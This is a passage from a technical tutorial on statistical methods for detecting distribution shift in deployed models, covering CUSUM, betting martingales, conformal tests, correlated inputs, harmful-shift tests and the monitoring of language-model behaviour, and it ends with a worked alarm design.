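One remedy is to divide α among the tests with a Bonferroni correction. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, compare two ways of dividing α over an endless series of tests. If the i-th test gets α/2^i, the critical value grows about as fast as the square root of the sample size, so waiting longer does not improve sensitivity. With a test after every 25 inputs, the detector never becomes sensitive to a shift much smaller than 0.23 standard deviations. If the i-th test gets a share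 proportional to 1/i², sensitivity improves with time, but the correction still loses power because it does not account for the overlap between successive samples.

### The CUSUM recursion

The cumulative-sum procedure, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, replaces the window with a running total that resets itself. It starts at S₀ = 0 and updates the total after each input:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + log [q(x_t)/p(x_t)]).

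The detector raises an alarm when the running total S_t reaches a threshold h. Because the log-ratio is negative on average under P and positive under Q, the total keeps returning to zero before the change and climbs after it.

For Gaussian scores with δ = 0.5, each score x adds 0.5x − 0.125 to the total. If the scores are 0.3, −1.2, 0.8, 1.5, 0.1 and 1.9, the totals are 0.025, 0, 0.275, 0.9, 0.825 and 1.65. The low second score resets the total to 0, and the detector then adds up evidence from the third score onwards. In effect, it tests every possible starting point for the change and keeps the one with the strongest evidence.

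If h = log γ, the average number of in-distribution inputs before a false alarm is at least γ, a result that *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022) states together with the delay. For large γ, the average delay is about

log γ / KL(Q‖P),

where the KL divergence is the average log-ratio under Q. For δ = 0.5 it is 0.125. With γ = 10,000, the threshold is 9.21 and the delay is about 74 inputs. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only 18 inputs.

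The threshold log γ is higher than necessary. A sharper approximation by David Siegmund gives about 140,000 inputs between false alarms at h = 9.21. Lowering h to about 6.55 reduces this to 10,000 and shortens the delay to about 49 inputs. Testing consecutive batches of 100 at α = 0.01 also gives one false alarm per 10,000 inputs, but the average delay is about 97 inputs when the change comes at a random point in a batch. Even the best batch size for this shift, about 40, gives a delay of about 65 inputs.

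*Beyond boundaries* (2024) explains that no procedure has the shortest delay for every possible time of change. In 1971 Gary Lorden therefore proposed minimising the worst-case delay, meaning the average delay after the least favourable earlier inputs and the least favourable moment of change. *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023) cites a proof that CUSUM is exactly optimal by this criterion for every required time between false alarms.

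That optimality depends on knowing Q. A designer who doesn't know Q can set δ to the smallest shift of interest. A CUSUM designed for δ = 0.5, with 10,000 inputs between false alarms, detects a shift of 2 after about 8 inputs, while one designed for a shift of 2 would need 4 to 5. The δ = 0.5 CUSUM needs about 200 inputs to detect a shift of 0.25 and about 1,500 to detect a shift of 0.1, which a CUSUM designed for 0.1 would detect after about 600.

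A detector with a finite mean time between false alarms will eventually raise one. *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times* shows that the time to a false alarm is roughly exponentially distributed, so the mean is enough to calculate the probability of a false alarm over any period. With a mean of 10,000 inputs, that probability is about 0.10 over 1,000 inputs and 0.63 over 10,000.

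### Testing by betting

A stricter guarantee limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm. The method imagines a gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against the hypothesis that the inputs come from P. Before each input, the gambler chooses a function b_t that gives a non-negative multiplier for every possible input, and then

W_t = W_{t−1} · b_t(x_t).

The only rule is that the average multiplier under P, given everything seen so far, must not exceed 1, so the wealth cannot grow on average while the inputs are in-distribution. Such a process is called a test martingale (strictly, a supermartingale), and its value at any time is an e-value. By Ville's inequality (1939), the probability under P that W_t ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The detector can therefore check the wealth after every input, indefinitely, and raise an alarm when it reaches 1/α.

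The likelihood ratio q(x)/p(x) is an allowed multiplier because its average under P is at most 1. For δ = 0.5, log wealth grows by 0.125 per input under Q. If the stream is out-of-distribution from the start, log wealth takes about 37 inputs to reach log 100, or 4.6, the threshold for α = 0.01.

Being able to stop at any time reduces a test's power somewhat. *Anytime Validity is Free* (2025) gives an example with 100 Gaussian observations, a shift of 0.3 and α = 0.05. An ordinary z-test, which is run once at the end, has a power of 0.91. The betting test has a power of 0.79, even though the gambler knows the size of the shift and the z-test does not use it.

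A late change is a bigger problem because the same bets lose 0.125 per input on average while the inputs are in-distribution. After 1,000 such inputs, the gambler needs about 1,000 out-of-distribution inputs to recover the losses. A detector can avoid this by letting new gamblers start at later times, and there are two ways to fund them.

The first gives each new gambler a fresh unit of wealth. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, use a total that follows the recursion

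R_t = (1 + R_{t−1}) · b_t(x_t).

After t in-distribution inputs, the gamblers have contributed t units, so their total wealth is at most t on average. If all inputs are in-distribution, an alarm raised when the total reaches γ therefore comes after at least γ inputs on average, the same kind of guarantee as CUSUM's. The detection delay does not grow when the change comes later.

The second way divides one unit among all the possible starting times. In *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026) give the gambler who starts at input s a share that falls slightly faster than 1/s, so that the shares add up to 1. This keeps the probability of ever raising a false alarm below α, but later gamblers start with less. If the gamblers know δ, then with δ = 0.5 and α = 0.01 the delay is about 126 inputs for a change after 1,000 inputs and about 192 for a change after a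 million.

Liu and colleagues prove that under such a guarantee the delay must grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of the time of change, even if the designer knows both P and Q. The operator of a service meant to run for years may prefer an occasional false alarm to a delay that keeps growing.

### Conformal martingales

A gambler who knows neither P nor Q can bet on ranks. A conformal test martingale does this by converting each new score to a p-value p_t, here its rank among all the scores so far, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If the inputs are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering is equally likely, these p-values are independent and uniform (after breaking ties at random). Multiplying the gambler's wealth by 1 + η(p_t − ½) is then a fair bet for any η between −2 and 2. With η = 1, a p-value of 0.9 raises the wealth by 40 per cent and a p-value of 0.1 lowers it by 40 per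 cent. The gambler uses earlier p-values to choose the sign and size of η.

When each score is compared with all earlier scores, a detector that has not yet raised an alarm after a shift becomes less likely to do so as scores from Q accumulate in the comparison set. A shift of δ = 0.5 first raises the average rank from 0.5 to 0.64, but after 1,000 inputs from P and another 1,000 from Q, half of the comparison scores come from Q and the average rank has fallen to 0.57.

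Ranking against a fixed reference set avoids this, but the reference set has its own sampling error, which a gambler could exploit to win steadily even when the inputs are in-distribution. Liu and colleagues build on a method that charges a fee on each bet, proportional to the size of the bet and to the possible error. With 1,000 reference inputs and 95 per cent confidence, the error in rank is at most 0.043. A shift of less than about 0.15 standard deviations moves the average rank by less than the fee, so the gambler cannot expect to profit from it however long the stream runs.

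*Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) instead uses the exact odds of where each new score will fall. N reference scores divide the number line into N + 1 gaps, and the first new score is equally likely to fall into any of them. Each new score makes its gap more likely for the next one, so the t-th new score has a probability of (1 + c)/(N + t) of falling into a gap that already contains c new scores. Bets at these odds need no fee, but the guarantee holds only on average over reference sets, as it does for the conformal p-values of Bates and colleagues.

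Liu and colleagues compared their detector with earlier conformal martingales at α = 0.05. The scores were the uncertainty (entropy) of an image classifier's predictions, and the change was a severe corruption of ImageNet photographs. With 1,000 reference images and 8,000 clean images before the change, their detector's median delay was 51 images, compared with 245 for the earlier fixed-reference method. It found 82 per cent of the changes within 100 images, and the earlier methods found none in that time. However, the bets detect only a change in the average rank. If the spread of the scores doubles while their average rank stays at one half, the wealth doesn't grow.

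The methods differ in what they guarantee and what they assume:

| Method | False alarms | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM with threshold log γ | at least γ inputs apart on average | known P, a chosen Q, independent inputs |
| Restarted gamblers, one new unit each | at least γ inputs apart on average | no bet is favourable under P |
| One unit of wealth in total | probability at most α, forever | no bet is favourable under P |
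| Conformal, ranks among all inputs | probability at most α, forever | exchangeable inputs |
| Conformal, fixed reference with fee | probability at most α, forever, for most reference sets | independent inputs from the same P as the reference set |

A poor choice of Q, or of bets, lengthens the delay but doesn't affect any of these guarantees.

### Dependent inputs

None of the guarantees survives if the scores of successive inputs are correlated and the detector ignores it. Suppose that the correlation between neighbouring scores is 0.9 and that it falls to 0.9² at a distance of two, 0.9³ at three, and so on. For long windows, the variance of the average is then larger than for independent scores by a factor of

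(1 + 0.9)/(1 − 0.9) = 19.

By this formula, 100 consecutive inputs carry as much information about the mean as about five independent ones. (The exact figure for a window of 100 is 5.8.)

A designer who sets the threshold on shuffled data will not notice the extra false alarms, because shuffling keeps every score but removes the correlation between neighbours, so window averages vary less than they do on the stream. The bootstrap in the typicality test has the same effect because it draws held-out inputs one by one. With M = 100 and a nominal rate of 0.01, the true false-alarm rate on the stream is 0.29. A correct threshold restores the rate of 0.01 but lowers the power for δ = 0.5 from almost 1 to 0.13, and reaching a power of 0.9 then takes about 980 consecutive inputs instead of 53.

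Betting tests fail for a related reason. After a high score, the next score is also likely to be high, so a gambler can profit even if the stream has not changed. A conformal martingale may correctly reject exchangeability, but its user wanted to know whether the stream had changed. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) therefore suggests defining a change in streams of interactions as a change in the distribution of the next observation given the past.

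*Model based Level Shift Detection in Autocorrelated Data Streams* (2019) describes two common remedies. One is to allow for the correlation when estimating the variance, which raises the threshold. The other is to predict each score from earlier ones and monitor the prediction errors, or residuals, which are uncorrelated if the prediction model is right. However, residuals are harder to interpret than the original scores.

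*A communication-efficient, online changepoint detection method for monitoring distributed sensor networks* (2024) reports tests in which a detector based on moving sums could end up always raising alarms when the data were autocorrelated. With a higher threshold, the detector found the change in most of the scenarios. The paper recommends using residuals when the correlation is strong.

Neither remedy restores the lost information. In the example, a lasting shift of 0.5 in the scores moves each residual after the first by only 0.115 of its standard deviation, because the prediction already includes most of the shift. A CUSUM on the residuals with γ = 10,000 has a delay of about 1,400 inputs, 19 times the delay for independent scores.

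Keeping only every twentieth input is simpler. It reduces the correlation between neighbouring kept inputs to 0.12 and loses about a quarter of the information. A designer can also set the threshold on unbroken stretches of in-distribution data. But 5,000 consecutive inputs contain only 50 non-overlapping windows of 100, too few to estimate a threshold that one window in 100 should exceed.

Parallel streams can also be correlated, for example when a public holiday affects all of a service's users. *Sequential Detection of Common Change in High-dimensional Data Stream* (2022) found in simulations that a component shared across streams sharply shortened the time to a false alarm. Correcting the threshold controlled false alarms, but detection took longer as the correlation increased.

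### Harmful and harmless shifts

Given enough inputs, even a test that allows for all of this will detect shifts too small to matter. At α = 0.01, a million independent inputs are enough to detect a shift of 0.0036 standard deviations with a power of 0.9. Hardly any real stream stays that close to its reference data, and even the official training and test images of MNIST differ detectably. A powerful detector on a busy service will therefore raise alarms about real but unimportant shifts.

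Podkopaev and Ramdas change the null hypothesis. Let the risk be the model's average loss, such as its error rate. Their test raises an alarm only if the risk on the stream exceeds the risk on the original data by more than a chosen tolerance. It works as follows:

1. Calculate an upper confidence limit for the original risk from labelled held-out data.
2. As labels for the stream arrive, update a lower confidence limit for the current risk, using a method that remains valid when one looks after every input.
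3. Raise an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper limit plus the tolerance.

In one simulation, the upper limit from 1,000 held-out points was about 0.025 above the estimated risk. With a tolerance of 0.05, detection then required confidence that the error rate had risen by about 0.075.

On handwritten digits, the test distinguished harmful changes from merely visible ones. Of the corruptions tried, only moving the digits within the image consistently raised a simple network's error rate by more than the tolerance of 10 percentage points, although it arguably looked the mildest to a human. In another experiment, fog over CIFAR-10 images was consistently harmful only at the highest severity.

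One version of the test allows the stream to keep changing and tracks the average risk since monitoring began. This average reacts slowly to a late change. If the error rate was 10 per cent for 10,000 inputs and then jumps to 30 per cent, the average passes 15 per cent only after another 3,333 inputs. Starting a new test at every input solves this, but the guarantee then applies to the mean time between false alarms. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) finds that its scheme detects larger increases in risk sooner.

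These tests need labels, which often arrive late or not at all. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) presents Detectron, which uses unlabelled inputs. The method starts from the idea that training data determine a classifier's predictions on some inputs but leave others open. Detectron trains up to five new classifiers to agree with the deployed one on the training data but disagree with it on as much of the new batch as possible. It does the same with batches of held-out in-distribution inputs to measure how much disagreement is normal. If disagreement on the new batch is higher than normal, the detector raises an alarm, because the deployed model's predictions there depend on arbitrary features of its training.

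Each cell of the table gives the share of OOD batches detected at α = 0.05 by two methods. The first figure is for the version of Detectron that measures the classifiers' uncertainty, and the second is for the KS test on classifier outputs that performed best in Rabanser and colleagues' experiments.

| Shift | 10 inputs | 20 inputs | 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1 (a newly collected test set) | 0.35, 0.07 | 0.56, 0.05 | 0.92, 0.12 |
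| Tissue slides from a different hospital | 0.97, 0.16 | 1.00, 0.38 | 1.00, 0.87 |
| Heart-disease records from another health system | 0.45, 0.13 | 0.88, 0.22 | 1.00, 0.46 |

On CIFAR-10.1, the KS test detected 7 per cent of batches of ten, barely more than its false-alarm rate. Detectron's three detection rates on CIFAR-10.1 follow the root-M rule closely, with an implied δ of 0.40, 0.40 and 0.43. All three shifts lower the classifier's accuracy, so these results do not show whether Detectron also flags harmless shifts. The test also takes a lot of computation because it trains new classifiers for every batch. On a stream, testing consecutive batches of 50 at α = 0.05 would give a false alarm every 1,000 inputs on average.

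*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, November 2026) adapts the idea to tabular foundation models, which classify the rows of a new table from labelled examples in their input, without retraining. Its detector briefly adjusts the model's last layers to change the model's predictions on the new batch while keeping those on a small labelled set correct. On in-distribution batches these two goals conflict, which keeps the error on the labelled set high. An unusually low error therefore indicates a shift.

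They tested batches of 128 inputs from 14 datasets at a false-alarm rate of 0.05. They called a shift harmful if it lowered accuracy by more than 4.8 percentage points, which was true of seven datasets. Averaging their results over each group of seven gives:

| Detector | Harmful shifts detected | Harmless shifts ignored |
|---|---|---|
| New detector, TabICL model | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| New detector, TabPFN model | 0.77 | 0.47 |
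| Classifier's confidence | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| MMD | 0.94 | 0.17 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.65 | 0.61 |

The new detector with TabICL has the best balance, but its lead over the classifier's plain confidence is modest. On bank-marketing and hospital-readmission data, it raised an alarm on almost every harmless batch. Nguyen and colleagues also used known OOD data to choose the learning rate for each dataset. Their false-alarm guarantee does not cover this choice, although they report similar average detection with a fixed rate.

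They explain that some false alarms of this kind must remain because accuracy changes only if inputs move into or out of the region where the model makes mistakes, and a detector without labels cannot locate that region. For the same reason, no test of inputs alone can detect a change in the correct answers, as when a disease begins to cause different outcomes in patients with the same records.

### Monitoring language models

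With a language model, the inputs may stay the same while the model itself changes, because a provider can update it without notice. The detector can then send its own prompts and treat the answers as the stream. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, send each prompt to the original model and the current one, and score both answers for a behaviour such as toxicity. A small neural network φ, trained on earlier answers, then sets the gambler's multiplier:

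(1 + φ(old score) − φ(new score)) / e^ε.

The tolerance ε allows small changes. If the two score distributions differ by at most ε, as measured by networks of this kind, the average multiplier is at most (1 + ε)/e^ε, which never exceeds 1.

With ε = 0 and α = 0.05, the test was used to detect versions of a Llama 3 model that had lost some of their safety training through fine-tuning. It detected almost 80 per cent of even the least altered versions within 2,000 samples, and more strongly altered versions took fewer. False-alarm rates stayed below 0.05 over 4,000 samples. In a comparison of two models' translations, 100 samples were nearly always enough. Richter and colleagues note that the test is not designed to find backdoors, which change behaviour only on rare prompts.

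A more informative score can reduce the sample size much further. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the single letter "x" and record the log-probabilities of the most likely first tokens of the reply. These log-probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, so the researchers compare averages with a permutation test. With ten samples from each model, the AUROC over 290 slightly altered models was 0.915, compared with 0.878 for a test on 100 algebra questions and 0.670 for MMD on longer replies. Hourly checks cost about $0.14 a year, compared with $332 for the algebra test and $146 for MMD.

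They then monitored 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months, comparing each window of 24 samples with the previous one. To avoid false alarms, they required the difference to exceed its recent average by 12 standard deviations and to be large in absolute terms. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with published weights. No provider confirmed any of them in detail, so the error rates of this rule are unknown. The method works only for endpoints that return log-probabilities, which were 23 per cent of those they could reach through one large gateway.

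Monitoring the quality of answers is harder, because another language model often scores them and that judge can change too. Li has the current judge regularly re-score a fixed set of answers that people have labelled. A change in the product cannot affect these scores, so a second betting test on them detects changes in the judge. When one version of Google's Gemini replaced another as judge, the method identified the change in all 60 runs. When a stricter prompt for the judge set off the main alarm, the method correctly attributed the alarm to the judge in 110 of 120 runs.

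Li also found that, at every labelling budget tried, a test that pooled all topics failed to detect a mild decline confined to one topic. Separate tests for each topic detected it at the same budgets.

Some recent methods learn which score to use while they monitor the stream. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues use the recursion for restarted gamblers and let a classifier, or a language model that suggests concepts, choose a new score before each input. This is allowed because the choice depends only on earlier inputs. On three real streams of text and images, including notes from an AI system that documents medical visits, the adaptive detectors were faster than fixed ones with the same false-alarm rate. The guarantee holds only in the limit of a large reference set, but 30 reference inputs were enough in the experiments.

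When labels cost money, the number of labelled examples matters more than the length of the stream. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) supplements scarce labels with plentiful automatic predictions. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) proves that, within a class of betting tests, a test with power close to 1 needs at least about log(1/α)/G draws, where G is the fastest growth in log-wealth per draw that any permitted way of choosing prompts can achieve. With α = 0.01 and G = 0.01, that is about 460 draws.

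### A worked two-level design

For example, an image classifier might receive 10,000 inputs a day, 50 from each of 200 accounts. Its scores have variance 1, and OOD inputs tend to score higher. The system checks each input individually to decide whether to trust its prediction, and runs CUSUM alarms on the whole stream and on each account.

The single-input check is allowed ten false alarms a day, so α is 0.001 and the threshold is 3.09. When an input scores above the threshold, the system withholds the classifier's answer and passes the input to a person. The check catches 82 per cent of inputs that come from a distribution with δ = 4, but it is nearly useless for detecting a slight change in the whole stream. If every score rises by 0.2, the number of flags goes from 10 to about 19 a day.

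Suppose the operators of the stream alarm accept one false alarm per million inputs, or 100 days, and the smallest shift of interest is 0.2. Neighbouring scores are correlated, so the operators average the scores in consecutive blocks of 50. On held-out stretches of the stream, these averages are nearly independent, but their variance is 0.1, five times what it would be if the inputs were independent. A shift of 0.2 is then 0.63 standard deviations of a block average, and the KL divergence is 0.2 per block. One false alarm per 20,000 blocks requires a threshold of log 20,000, or 9.9. The detection delay is therefore about 9.9/0.2, or 50 blocks, which is 2,500 inputs or six hours.

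Some OOD inputs may score lower than usual, as house numbers do under a likelihood model. A second CUSUM can monitor for falling scores. If the two CUSUMs split the allowed false-alarm rate equally, detection takes about four blocks longer.

The stream alarm will not detect a change in one account, because if that account's scores rise by 1, the average over the whole stream rises by only 0.005. The operators therefore run a separate CUSUM for each account and allow one more false alarm per 100 days across all 200. This allows each account one false alarm per million of its own inputs, which gives a threshold of 13.8. If the account's inputs are independent once its usual average has been subtracted, the delay for a shift of 1 is about 28 inputs, or just over half a day. Monitoring 200 accounts instead of one adds only 11 inputs to this delay, because the threshold grows with the logarithm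 of the number of inputs allowed per false alarm.

| | Single-input check | Stream alarm | Account alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-alarm budget | 10 a day | 1 per 100 days | 1 per 100 days in total |
| Shift of interest | 4 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Threshold | score of 3.09 | total of 9.9 | total of 13.8 |
| Delay | none | 2,500 inputs (6 hours) | 28 inputs (13 hours) |

The budgets also depend on the reference data. If the operators estimate the normal mean from 50,000 consecutive inputs, the estimate has a standard error of 0.01. An error of that size in the wrong direction cuts the guaranteed time between false stream alarms from 100 days to about 37. The operators should therefore keep refining the estimate while the stream is known to be normal.

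An alarm usually leads to an investigation, a repair of the data pipeline or retraining, as *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes. In this design, the operators would respond as follows:

1. Find the last time the CUSUM total was zero, which is an estimate of when the change began, and look for a new camera, file format or software version at about that time.
2. Compare the accounts. An alarm in one account points to its owner, while a rise across many accounts suggests a common cause.
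3. Lower the threshold of the single-input check from 3.09 to 2.33 in the meantime. This sends about 100 in-distribution inputs a day to a person instead of ten.
4. Label a random sample of inputs from after the estimated change. About 100 labels are enough to distinguish an error rate of 20 per cent from the usual 10 per cent, with a false-alarm rate of 0.05 and a power of 0.9.
5. If the error rate has risen, repair the pipeline, retrain the model or return to an earlier version. If it hasn't, collect new reference data from the changed stream and restart the CUSUM.

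New inputs should be added to the reference set only after their labels are available. A detector that adds recent inputs automatically would soon treat a harmful shift as normal.
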